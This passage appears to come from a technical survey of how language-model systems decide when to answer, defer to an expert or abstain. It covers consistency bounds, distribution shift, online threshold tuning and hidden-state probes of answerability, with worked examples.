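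Someone who puts a gate in front of a finished language model gives up these gains, since the model no longer adapts to the expert. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, analyse this two-stage case, in which the predictor h stays fixed and only the rejector learns. They go back to a constant abstention penalty c and propose the loss

1{h(x) ≠ y} · Φ(−r(x)) + c · Φ(r(x)),

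where Φ is a decreasing function such as Φ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)), the logistic loss. The first term pushes r down on queries that the model gets wrong. The second pushes r up on every query, with a force proportional to c. Setting the derivative of the average to zero shows where they balance:

r(x) = log( c / (1 − p(x)) ).

This is positive exactly when 1 − p(x) < c, which is Chow's rule again. In the previous section's worked example, with c = 0.3, the three groups would get scores of 1.79, 0.18 and −0.98, so the gate would admit the first two.

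### What the consistency bound covers

A trained rejector never reaches the exact minimum, so it matters how much a near miss can cost. Let R be the class of rejectors under consideration. Write L_abs(r) for the expected abstention loss of a rejector r, L_Φ(r) for its expected surrogate loss, and L* for the lowest value of either within R. Mao and colleagues prove that

L_abs(r) − L*_abs(R) + M_abs(R) ≤ Γ( [L_Φ(r) − L*_Φ(R) + M_Φ(R)] / c ).

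In words, a rejector that comes close to the lowest surrogate loss also comes close to the lowest abstention loss. Γ is an increasing function that depends on the choice of Φ. The M terms, called "minimizability gaps", measure how much worse the best single rejector in R does than an ideal that could pick a different member of R for every query. They are zero if R contains all functions, but otherwise M_Φ(R) can keep the right-hand side above zero however well training goes.

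The bound can be loose, and actual gates may do far better than it guarantees. For the logistic loss, we can take Γ(t) = √(2t). With c = 0.3 and no gaps, the surrogate loss must then be within 0.000015 of its minimum to guarantee that the gate loses at most 0.01 more per query than the best gate.

The choice of distribution matters more for a deployed gate. The inequality holds for any distribution of queries, but both sides must use the same one, so a low surrogate loss on last year's queries does not guarantee a low abstention loss on this year's. The inequality also compares a rejector only with others in R. If every rejector in R uses only the length of a query, even the best one can be useless. Because the losses are expectations, an operator with a finite training set also needs a further argument about sampling error.

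The constant penalty leaves out the expert's mistakes. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) extends the two-stage bounds to several experts whose costs vary with the query and the right answer. Some guarantees weaken in this extension. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) note that the two-stage losses are realizable H-consistent for constant costs but not when the cost is the expert's own error.

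In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) train a rejector for a fixed model in another way. They reweight the data twice, first to favour cases the model handles well and then to favour cases the expert handles well, and train the rejector to estimate the ratio between the two reweighted distributions. An operator can then change how often the system defers by moving a threshold, without retraining.

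### When a confidence threshold is not enough

The simplest alternative to a learned rejector is to defer whenever the model's confidence is low. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a threshold on p(x) matches the best rule at every deferral rate if p(x) ranks queries in the same order as p(x) − e(x). The two orders are the same, for instance, when the expert is equally reliable on every query, but they differ when the expert is weak on the same queries the model is unsure about.

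In the earlier example, the model's success probability is 0.95 on 500 of the 1,000 queries, 0.75 on 300 and 0.2 on 200. Suppose the expert is right with probability 0.95 on the first two groups and 0.1 on the third, and each consultation carries a penalty of 0.1.

| Groups deferred | Expected errors | Fees | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 260 | 0 | 260 |
| Third | 280 | 20 | 300 |
| Second and third | 220 | 50 | 270 |
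| All | 220 | 100 | 320 |
| Second only | 200 | 30 | 230 |

A confidence threshold has to defer the third group before the second, so it can produce only the first four rows. The best of these is never to consult the expert. A rejector that has learned where the expert is good can defer the second group alone and save 30.

Unanswerable questions produce the same pattern, since the model is unsure of them and the expert can't answer them either. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe a similar problem with randomly wrong labels, where a confidence threshold triggers a second opinion that is no better than the first. Even the best rule in the table leaves the model to answer the third group, which accounts for 160 of the 200 remaining errors. If the system could also decline, at a penalty of 0.3 per question, that group would add only 60 to the total, which would fall to 130. A gate that can defer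 to an expert therefore benefits from estimating answerability as well as expected correctness, because a low p(x) alone doesn't show whether to defer or decline.

Without an expert, a threshold on the true p(x) is optimal, so a separate rejector can do better than the model's confidence only by estimating p(x) more accurately. Jitkrittum and colleagues acknowledge that confidence thresholds work remarkably well in many cascades, which are chains of models that try the cheapest one first. But a cascade uses the first model's confidence after that model has run, while a gate must predict both p(x) and e(x) from the query.

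### Experts who change over time

All of this assumes that e(x) does not change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper makes the rejector depend on time, so that it compares the predictor with the expert's current accuracy. One version has a separate deferral output for each time step. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step and also receives the expert's most recent known result.

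They tested both on sequences of 50 CIFAR-10 images, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. Compared with a standard rejector that ignored time, the recurrent version raised the combined system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7% and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the three experts. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last could be due to chance, with 200 answers per annotator. On chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist who tired over the week, average AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.836. Mou and colleagues deliberately exaggerated the tiredness to tell the methods apart.

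Most of the benefit came from drift that was already included in the rejector's training. Withholding all feedback about the annotators lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when an expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but even then it added at most 0.58 points for one annotator. The system also gets information about the expert's accuracy only from cases it defers, so if it stops deferring, it can't detect that the expert has recovered.

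*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) drops the separate training phase. Queries arrive one at a time, the available experts change, and the system finds out only whether the action it chose was correct. To learn about the other actions, it sometimes picks one at random, with probability min(1/2, t^(−1/3)) in round t, which is half the time at first and still 10% in round 1,000. Random choices may be tolerable when sorting news articles, but they would not be for an agent that can delete files.

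Dang and colleagues measure success by regret, the system's total loss over T rounds minus that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. They prove that expected regret grows no faster than T^(2/3) for linear scoring functions, assuming the surrogate has no minimizability gap. The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks as T^(−1/3), so cutting it by a factor of ten takes a thousand times as many rounds.

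They also prove a faster rate, √T, for cases where one action holds at least a share 1 − 1/√T of the total score, which is 99% for T = 10,000. A label's score is its probability, and an expert's score is 1 minus its expected cost. The labels' scores sum to 1, so no expert can hold more than half of the total. The condition therefore holds only if one label is almost certain and every available expert is almost worthless, which leaves little room for deferral.

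In the main experiment, the system sorted 100,000 Reuters news articles into four topics with the help of three simulated experts. Each expert was reliable on two topics and guessed on the others, and both the topics and the experts' availability changed during the run. Over five runs, the system mostly consulted experts on articles they could classify, and its accuracy rose while the experts drifted. The system used a different update rule from the one in the proofs, so the regret bounds do not strictly apply.

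### From labels to free-form answers

Most of these theorems concern classifiers that choose from a fixed list of answers. The Mozannar-Sontag surrogate requires a score for every possible answer, so it cannot be used for generated text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible 20-token answers. Several differently worded answers may also be right.

The two-stage theory carries over much better. Its loss uses only one fact about the model's answer, whether it was wrong, and the derivation of r(x) above does not depend on the number of labels. If the model samples its answers, p(x) becomes an average over samples and the argument still holds. Someone still has to grade the answers, and a gate trained on an unreliable grader's verdicts learns to predict those verdicts, so the bound applies to them rather than to the model's actual errors.

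Grades can also give partial credit. Soen and colleagues show that the best rule for deferring holds for any loss, although their exact consistency result covers only right-or-wrong grading. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (Rayan and Tewari, 2025) proves consistency for a fixed predictor with any bounded loss, provided the cost of the expert is also bounded and stays above zero. Its rejector assigns each token to either the model or the expert. Treating a whole answer as a single step turns the rejector into a gate.

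Rayan and Tewari's experiments show that a consistent loss helps little when the rejector decides on a whole answer at once. A small language model wrote 20-token summaries of news articles and could defer to a larger one. They plotted summary quality against the number of tokens deferred and compared each rejector with deferring at random. The best possible rejector would have improved on random deferral by 15.5%. A rejector trained to predict which model would write the better summary did no better than random (−0.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 across runs), and the best threshold on the likelihood of the finished summary gained 0.4%. Deciding token by token gained 7.6%.

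The difference between the two summarisers was small and each run had only 100 test articles, so this result is weak evidence against gates in general. On a route-planning task, thresholds on the likelihood of the whole route improved on random deferral by up to 6.2%, but the learned whole-answer rejector again did no better than random deferral. The bounds guarantee a rejector close to the best in its class, but even the best is hardly better than random deferral if the query contains little information about how well the model will do.

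## What theory can guarantee when the queries change

Suppose the mix of queries changes after the gate from the 1,000-query example is deployed. The three groups had 500, 300 and 200 members and now have 200, 300 and 500. The gate's threshold is still 0.7, so it still answers the first two groups, on which the model's success probability is 0.95 and 0.75, and refuses the third. It answers 500 queries with 10 + 75 = 85 expected errors, and selective risk rises from 12.5% to 17%. Each decision is still optimal because no query's chance of success has changed.

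Now suppose the model's true success rate on the middle group also falls to 0.5, while the gate's score for that group stays at 0.75. The gate answers the same 500 queries, but expected errors rise to 10 + 150 = 160 and selective risk rises to 32%.

| Situation | Answered | Expected errors | Selective risk | Total cost | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 800 | 100 | 12.5% | 160 | 160 |
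| New mix | 500 | 85 | 17% | 235 | 235 |
| New mix, middle group at 0.5 | 500 | 160 | 32% | 310 | 250 |

If only the mix of queries changes, the scores stay correct but their average shifts. This breaks a guarantee about selective risk, even one backed by a binomial certificate from the old queries, but an operator who set a penalty per abstention doesn't need to change anything. A change in the relation between score and success is worse, because the gate should now refuse the middle group, and a threshold chosen from the old data will make it do so only by luck.

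### Correcting for a changed mix

An operator who knows how the mix has changed can correct for it using the old labels. Let P be the distribution of the old queries and Q that of the new ones, and give each old query the weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). Selective risk on the new queries is then

E_P[ w(x) · 1{x admitted, answer wrong} ] / E_P[ w(x) · 1{x admitted} ].

In the example, the weights are 0.4, 1 and 2.5, and the formula gives 85/500 = 17% without any new labels. The operator can also calculate that keeping selective risk at 10% would require reducing coverage from 67% to 27%.

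In practice, the operator has to estimate the weights from unlabelled new queries. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends finite-sample risk control to shifted data when the weights are bounded, but notes that a guarantee with estimated weights also requires controlling the estimation error.

That error can prevent certification. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) considers an operator who must answer at least a set share of the new queries and keep the error rate on those answers below a set limit. The operator needs labelled old queries to certify the error rate and unlabelled new ones to certify the share answered. If the operator knows only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure works for every shift within that limit, whatever the sample size. The paper therefore assumes that the shift follows a model with a fixed number of query types,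 specified in advance. In 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure issued a certificate in 583 when it used exact weights and in only 8 when it used estimated ones, and none of those certificates was false. In a test with real data, where the queries shifted from SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia passages to NewsQA's questions about news articles, the procedure certified nothing.

### Why some abstention is unavoidable

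Weights cannot correct for a query that the old distribution never produces. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why no learner can be accurate on arbitrary new inputs if it has to answer them all.

*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) points out that the training data may not determine the right label, because an input that never appeared in training could have any label without contradicting that data. Whatever the learner predicts for such an input could therefore be wrong, and a new distribution can put most of its weight on that input.

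The other reason applies even to familiar inputs. A classifier that errs on one old input in a thousand has an error rate of 100% if the new distribution consists of that input alone. Goldwasser and colleagues are thinking of spammers, who can resend any image that evades a filter. Likewise, a user who finds one request that wrongly gets past a gate can send it repeatedly.

Assuming that the right labels stay the same when the queries change (covariate shift) is not enough to guarantee low error on the new queries. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents theorems showing that adding either one of two natural assumptions is still not enough. The first is that a single classifier does well on both old and new data, and the second is that the available classifiers can hardly tell the two distributions apart. With only the second added, the learner's error can exceed one half with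 high probability. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a guarantee against arbitrary shift needs either structural assumptions or a learner that doesn't commit to an action on every input.

### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues let the learner abstain and also give it a batch of unlabelled examples from the new distribution. A simple case shows why the learner needs both. Suppose the right label of a number is 1 inside some unknown interval and 0 outside it, and every training example is labelled 0. The interval may then lie in any gap between neighbouring training points. Rejecting every gap would reject nearly everything, including future examples like the old ones. With the new data, the learner can reject only the gaps that contain more than k new points and answer 0 elsewhere. Since the interval fits inside a single gap, this causes at most k errors.

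In general, the learner outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which to use it. If f is the true labelling, two rates measure its performance:

reject_P = Pr[x ∉ S], with x drawn from P

err_Q = Pr[x ∈ S and h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from Q.

A learner PQ-learns a class C of functions if, for every P, every Q and every f in C, the sum of the two rates is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples it needs and its running time must grow at most polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

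It may seem odd to count rejections on the old distribution. But if all the new inputs are unfamiliar, the learner may have to reject them all, so no fixed limit on new rejections is possible. A relative one is:

reject_Q ≤ reject_P + TV(P, Q),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For the changed mix above, TV is 0.3, so a selector that rejects 5% of old queries rejects at most 35% of new ones. A second inequality is tighter here. No group has become more than 2.5 times as common, so the selector rejects at most 2.5 × 5% = 12.5%.

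The rate err_Q counts errors as a share of all new queries, including the rejected ones, so it is not the same as selective risk. If err_Q is 5% and the learner answers only 10% of the new queries, half of its answers may be wrong.

The algorithm, Rejectron, first fits h to the labelled training data and starts with S containing every input. It then searches C for a classifier that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the new examples. If it finds one, it removes from S every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such classifier remains. This controls errors because f is a candidate, so the search would continue if h were still wrong on too many accepted new examples. It controls rejections because the algorithm never removes a training example, so it seldom removes similar inputs.

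With n labelled old examples and n unlabelled new ones, the result is err_Q ≤ 2ε* and reject_P ≤ ε*, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

Here d is the VC dimension of C, the largest number of inputs that functions in C can label in every possible way. For d = 10, bringing ε* down to 0.05 takes about 440,000 examples of each kind. A linear probe on a hidden state with 4,096 entries has a VC dimension of 4,097, so the same target would take about 260 million. These are worst-case figures, and real data may need far fewer. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the square root is unavoidable for some classes, where no learner can do better than order √(d/n). Ordinary learning without a shift achieves roughly d/n. Halving the error under a shift therefore takes about four times as much data, instead of twice as much.

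A gate could use this theory by letting h predict whether a query is answerable and abstaining outside S. Answerability fits the assumption that f stays fixed, at least while the available information stays the same. Expected correctness fits it less well, because updates can change which queries the model gets right, and a model that samples its answers may get the same query right once and wrong the next time. Goldwasser and colleagues allow for noise, but with a weaker guarantee. If the best classifier in C is wrong on a share η of both old and new examples, no learner can guarantee error and rejection rates below the order of √η, so with 1% noise the best possible guarantee is something like 10%.

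### Abstaining at a cost, and doing it efficiently

The square-root price results partly from the demand for few rejections on old data. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, return to Chow's cost c per abstention and consider only the new examples. Their method takes every classifier that fits the training labels, works out the worst loss that any of them could imply on the new batch, and picks the abstentions that make this worst case as small as possible. The expected loss per new example is then at most

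c · TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n) / n.

The first term is the loss a learner would incur if it knew which new examples lay outside the old distribution and abstained on exactly those. The second term is the usual loss from learning without a shift. For d = 10, it falls to 0.05 at about 5,600 examples.

For the changed mix with c = 0.3, the first term is 0.09. Kalai and Kanade also prove a version without this term, which applies whenever no input has become more than k times as common. In that version, the second term is k times as large. With k = 2.5, the new mix would therefore require more data but no extra abstentions. Abstention is worthwhile when the new queries include kinds that the old data hardly covered.

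Both methods rely on a subroutine that finds the best classifier in C for any labelled dataset, which can be computationally infeasible even for simple classes. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) avoid this subroutine in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* by assuming that the training inputs follow a well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian. Their algorithm searches for a polynomial whose square is much larger on average over the new data than over the old distribution. Where that square is very large, nearly all the points must be outliers, so the algorithm can discard them all without losing many ordinary inputs. For linear classifiers without noise, the running time grows as the input dimension to the power of log(1/ε), whereas earlier methods took time exponential in some power of the dimension. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution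 Shift* (2026) takes a similar approach, fitting the classifier on labelled old data and then filtering with unlabelled data from both distributions.

Testable learning with distribution shift (TDS) is a cruder option that accepts or rejects a whole test set. Earlier TDS algorithms could reject a test set after a tiny shift, while those of Goel and colleagues tolerate a moderate one. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that a TDS learner can serve as a building block for a PQ learner, which chooses individual inputs, even though TDS looks much weaker.

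### One query at a time

A gate has to decide on each query as it arrives, and a fixed gate has no batch of new queries to compare it with, so it can miss shifts that are visible only in a group. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, each of which might look normal although a cluster of similar ones would be suspicious.

An operator can partly make up for this by storing recent queries. Kalai and Kanade handle a single new input by swapping it for one member of a stored batch and running their method again. This gives a valid decision before the model answers, provided the stored queries come from the same distribution as the new one. It therefore fails just after a shift, when the stored queries all predate the change. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the selector later, for instance once a day, to flag decisions for inspection.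 This approach suits an image filter better than an agent.

Theory guarantees less when nothing is known about the order of the queries. In the harshest versions of this setting, a learner cannot learn even intervals on a line. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) studies a milder version, in which ordinary queries arrive at random from a fixed distribution and an adversary inserts any number of others. The learner isn't told which are which. Every wrong answer counts against it, but an abstention counts against it only on an ordinary query.

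*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds on mistakes and abstentions over T rounds. A learner that knows the ordinary distribution can keep its mistakes below d · log(1 + T)/log(4/3), with at most two expected abstentions on ordinary queries. For d = 10 and a million rounds, that is about 480 mistakes. If the distribution is unknown and the adversary fixes its queries in advance, the learner can limit mistakes to the order of T^a and abstentions to the order of d · T^(1−a), for any 0 ≤ a < 1. No learner can improve on this trade-off in general. Balancing the two gives about √(dT) of each, or 3,200 in the same example, up to a constant factor.

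The guarantee for an unknown distribution still holds, with slightly worse constants, if the learner never sees the correct label after abstaining. This is the case for a gate, because a refused query produces no answer to grade. But the learner still needs the true label after every answer, and the labelling must never change. The bound for a known distribution holds even against an adversary who reacts to the learner's decisions. For an unknown distribution, Blanchard and colleagues have near-optimal bounds against such an adversary only for classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers.

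### Ranking by likelihood ratio

Without a batch or feedback, a designer can still choose a score whose order survives a change of mix. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, treat the decision as a test between two hypotheses, that the model will be right and that it will be wrong. By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test thresholds the ratio

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x),

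where p_c is the density of inputs the model gets right and p_w that of inputs it gets wrong. At any given rate of rejecting correct answers, no other rule accepts fewer wrong ones.

This turns out to be Chow's ordering in another form. If a is the model's overall accuracy, Bayes' rule gives

s(x) = [p(x) / (1 − p(x))] · [(1 − a) / a],

so ranking queries by s(x) is the same as ranking them by expected correctness. How common x is cancels out of the ratio. A change of mix alters only the constant factor (1 − a)/a, so the order stays optimal under pure covariate shift even though the threshold on s may need to move. In the last row of the table above, however, p(x) itself has changed for the middle group, and a ratio estimated from old data would be as wrong as the original score.

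In practice, the ratio is hard to estimate. Heng and Soh compare an input's distance to the nearest training examples that the model got right with its distance to the nearest ones it got wrong. Their main tests used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and six variants with sketches, corrupted images and other changes. With CLIP, a model that matches images to text, selective risk averaged over all coverage levels was 9.8% using ordinary nearest-neighbour distance and 5.9% using the comparison of the two distances. The gap between the model's two highest raw scores alone gave 5.7%, and combining it with the distances gave 5.0%.

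On shifted Amazon product reviews, the gain nearly disappeared. The best combination had an average selective risk of 13.6%, compared with 13.9% for the model's highest class probability alone. Heng and Soh leave text-generating language models to future work. A gate could compute the same distances between hidden states of queries, but when a query is far from every training example, both distances are large and their ratio provides little information.

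### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

An operator who can't predict a shift may be able to react to it. ExAUL, the algorithm in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025), adjusts the threshold after every query using only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answers shown. It keeps a weight for each of 1,000 candidate thresholds and picks one at random, with probability proportional to its weight. It then lowers the weights of thresholds that would have led to too many errors or needless abstentions.

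One piece of feedback bears on many thresholds at once. If the system shows an answer with a score of 0.8, every threshold up to 0.8 would have shown it too, so the same thumbs-down counts against all of them. If the system abstains, every threshold above the score would also have abstained. Using this structure, Lee and colleagues prove that even when an adversary chooses each question after seeing all earlier decisions, selective risk over the whole stream exceeds its target by at most the order of

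√(ln H / T) / coverage,

where H is the number of thresholds and T the number of queries. The full bound includes constants that matter. After 30,000 queries at 80% coverage, it allows selective risk to be about 9 percentage points above the target, with 95% confidence. Reducing this to one point takes about 2.6 million queries.

In experiments, ExAUL did better than the bound requires. GPT-5.4 answered 30,000 questions with a target risk of 10%, and the stream switched halfway from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries and is harder for the model. ExAUL kept the risk under control, but the risk rose sharply after the switch for a version that learned only about the threshold it had drawn. When the stream moved to medical exam questions, ExAUL stayed close to its target by abstaining more often.

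Over 60,000 randomly mixed questions, the overall risk was 7.0% when Natural Questions, the harder set, made up a fifth of the stream and 13.8% when it made up four fifths. The risk within each set barely depended on the mix, at roughly 16% to 21% for Natural Questions and 5% to 7% for TriviaQA. A user who asks only the harder kind of question therefore sees an error rate well above the 10% target, even when the stream as a whole meets it.

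The quality of the confidence score also limits what feedback can achieve. On Natural Questions, 44.5% of GPT-5.4's answers tied at the highest score, and 14.8% of those were wrong. No threshold can separate tied answers, so a target error rate below 14.8% pushes the algorithm towards refusing everything.

As tested, ExAUL checks answers after the model generates them, because its score measures how well an answer agrees with five other sampled answers. But the proof holds for any score, including one computed from the query alone, so a pre-response gate could use the same method. The gate would also depend on mistakes, because the algorithm uses wrong answers that users have already received to detect that its threshold is too low.

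### Shifts that the text does not show

All these methods treat two queries as alike if their scores or representations are alike. In the earlier comparison with a post-answer check, the middle group consisted of 200 queries with a success probability of 0.95 and 100 with a success probability of 0.35, which the gate couldn't tell apart. If the new traffic contains 75 of the easier kind and 225 of the harder kind, the group's success rate falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The relation between score and success then appears to have changed, although no query has become harder. Reweighting won't reveal the problem, because the group still makes up 300 of every 1,000 queries.

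Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, bound the damage that such hidden differences can do. They may lie outside the text, such as who wrote it, or in details that the model's representation loses. The bound on the gap between the true average loss on new data and the estimate from reweighted old data is

|true loss − estimated loss| ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

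An operator can estimate two of these quantities from data: σ, the typical error when predicting the loss from the representation, and ν, which grows with the size of the weights. The other three depend on the hidden variables. C_Y measures how much these variables would improve the prediction of the loss, C_D measures how much they would change the weights, and ρ measures how closely the two effects are correlated.

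For the middle group, σ is 0.43 and ν is 1, because the visible weights haven't changed. The hidden difference gives C_Y = 0.65, C_D = 0.88 and ρ = 1. The product is 0.25, which equals the rise in the group's error rate from 25% to 50%. But an operator who sees only the scores can't calculate C_Y, C_D or ρ, and setting any of them to zero would give the old estimate of 25%.

Lin and colleagues tested the approach with GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics, moving from the MATH benchmark to altered versions of its problems. Standard reweighting overestimated performance when the alterations were superficial, and did so by more when they changed the logic of the problem. The bound met the true performance once the assumed strength of the hidden variables was high enough, but finding that level required labels for the new problems.

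Without such labels, the operator has to guess. Lin and colleagues suggest hiding some known features and measuring how much their absence matters, to get a plausible scale for the unknown ones. That scale varies widely by task. When they trained models to minimise the worst case, the best value of ρ · C_Y · C_D was about 0.8 for predicting the emotional tone of sentences and 0.06 for detecting hate speech. Assuming too much hidden variation made the models worse. The bound also covers the average loss over all queries, so a gate would need a separate bound for the queries it admits.

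## Experiments on reading answerability before the first token

The theory so far takes the gate's score as given. In most experiments on language models, the score is calculated from the model's hidden states while it reads the query, using little more than averaging.

### Building a gate from hidden states

The designer starts with questions whose answers are known, runs the model once over each, and saves the hidden state at the last token of the prompt for every layer being tested. The model then answers, and the designer marks each answer right or wrong. The designer uses the last token's state because these models process text from left to right, so only that state can depend on the whole prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adds that a single linear projection turns this state into the scores for the first token of the answer, and that no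 generated text can affect it.

The simplest probe, as noted earlier, uses two average hidden states: μ₊ for questions the model got right and μ₋ for those it got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take the difference between them as the direction of correctness,

w = μ₊ − μ₋,

and score a new hidden state h by its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint:

score(h) = (h − ½(μ₊ + μ₋)) · w / ‖w‖.

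Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If μ₊ = (4, 3) and μ₋ = (0, 0), then w = (4, 3), its length is 5 and the midpoint is (2, 1.5). A new question with h = (3, 2) scores (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 3) / 5 = 1.1, which is positive, so the question falls on the side of the right answers.

The designer also has to choose a layer. To do this, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions and tried every second layer in small models and every fourth in large ones. Scores from early layers were poor at ranking questions. Performance levelled off around the middle of the network, and the best layer usually lay between the middle and the end. They report only AUROC, which measures ranking, so an operator still needs a threshold to turn the score into a gate. The threshold can come from Chow's rule (after converting scores to probabilities)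 or from a certificate on held-out queries.

The labels determine what the gate estimates. The same calculation gives a direction for expected correctness if the labels mark answers as right or wrong, and for answerability if they mark questions as answerable or unanswerable. Many researchers use logistic regression instead of the difference of means. It fits a weight for each entry of the hidden state, so it can account for noisy or redundant entries, but it can also overfit when there are few examples.

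### Asking the model, or reading only the question

A designer could simply ask the model how likely it is to answer correctly, as a percentage. A variant needs no generated text. Chen and colleagues ask the model to say yes or no to whether it can answer the query accurately, and read the raw scores z that it gives to the two words:

P(YES) = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)).

Their method, Internal Confidence, applies the same conversion to the hidden states of other layers and tokens and takes a weighted average. The weights are proportional to e^(−d²), where d is the distance from the last layer or the last token, so the last layer gets 72% of the weight and the one before it gets 27%. Because the weights are fixed in advance, the method needs no training examples.

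Chen and colleagues tested their method on trivia, science questions and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The average AUROC was 0.60 for a model with 3.8 billion parameters, 0.64 for one with 8 billion and 0.67 for one with 14 billion. On GSM8K, the method scored 0.67 with the largest model and took 0.3 seconds per query. Using the probability of the finished answer scored slightly higher, at 0.69, but took 25 seconds. They acknowledge that their method still lags behind those that use the answer. It is a fast starting point for an operator with no labelled data, but an AUROC of 0.67 leaves a lot of overlap between the two groups.

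The other obvious baseline is a classifier that learns from past results which questions the model tends to get wrong, using only a numerical summary of each question's text and not the model's hidden states. If this classifier does as well as a probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the model has information about its own abilities.

### Trivia as a training set

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared all three approaches on six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the direction and the text classifier on TriviaQA, a broad set of trivia questions, and tested both on five other sets: the birth years of notable people, the countries of cities, Olympic gold medals, simple arithmetic and GSM8K. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

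| Test set | Direction in hidden states | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text classifier beat the hidden states for five of the six models, so testing on that dataset alone would miss the hidden states' advantage on new sets of factual questions. The direction scored higher than the better of the two other methods for each model, by 0.06 to 0.12 on notable people and 0.07 to 0.22 on cities. On medals, the gain was at most 0.11, and for one model the direction did worse than the text classifier. On arithmetic, the direction was far ahead for five models,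 but the 70-billion-parameter Llama's stated confidence scored higher (0.91 against 0.84).

About 160 questions were enough to find a robust direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of 48,540. Some models occasionally replied "I don't know" even though the prompt demanded an answer, and those questions scored lower than the ones they answered incorrectly. The direction therefore seems to track something like confidence.

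The score may also track fame. For one model, the correct answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One high-scoring wrong answer gave a birth year ten years too late for A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*. Fame is a useful cue for factual questions, since models have read more about famous people, but it would not indicate whether a question has a false premise.

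The directions fitted on the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, except those for people and cities. This suggests each direction partly reflects cues specific to its own dataset. The TriviaQA direction probably transfers best because the questions in that dataset are varied and so contain fewer such cues.

Probes trained on mathematics can predict success on mathematics problems, so the failure on GSM8K concerns transfer from trivia. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained such probes and reached 0.84 for a small mathematics model that always chose its most probable next token, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on word frequencies and 0.61 for question length. For a small general-purpose model, however, question length did better than the probe (0.73 against 0.68), and probes of this kind weaken when a model reasons for longer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable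 from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports similar results for programming. A probe on the last prompt token predicted whether the model's first program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length. An operator can therefore build a gate for mathematics or code, but needs labelled examples from that domain.

### A gate for database queries

*LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for systems that translate questions into SQL, the language of database queries. When a question is ambiguous or asks for a column that does not exist, the model may still write a query that runs and returns a misleading number. The gate uses one middle layer of the model to estimate whether the question is answerable, and blocks unanswerable questions before the model writes any SQL.

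The prompt for such a system contains a long description of the database, and only a few words of it may reveal the problem. Averaging over the whole prompt can dilute that evidence. Ren and colleagues therefore use a small neural network with 19 million parameters that processes every token's hidden state and learns which ones to emphasise. Training takes about 300 examples and ten minutes on one graphics processor.

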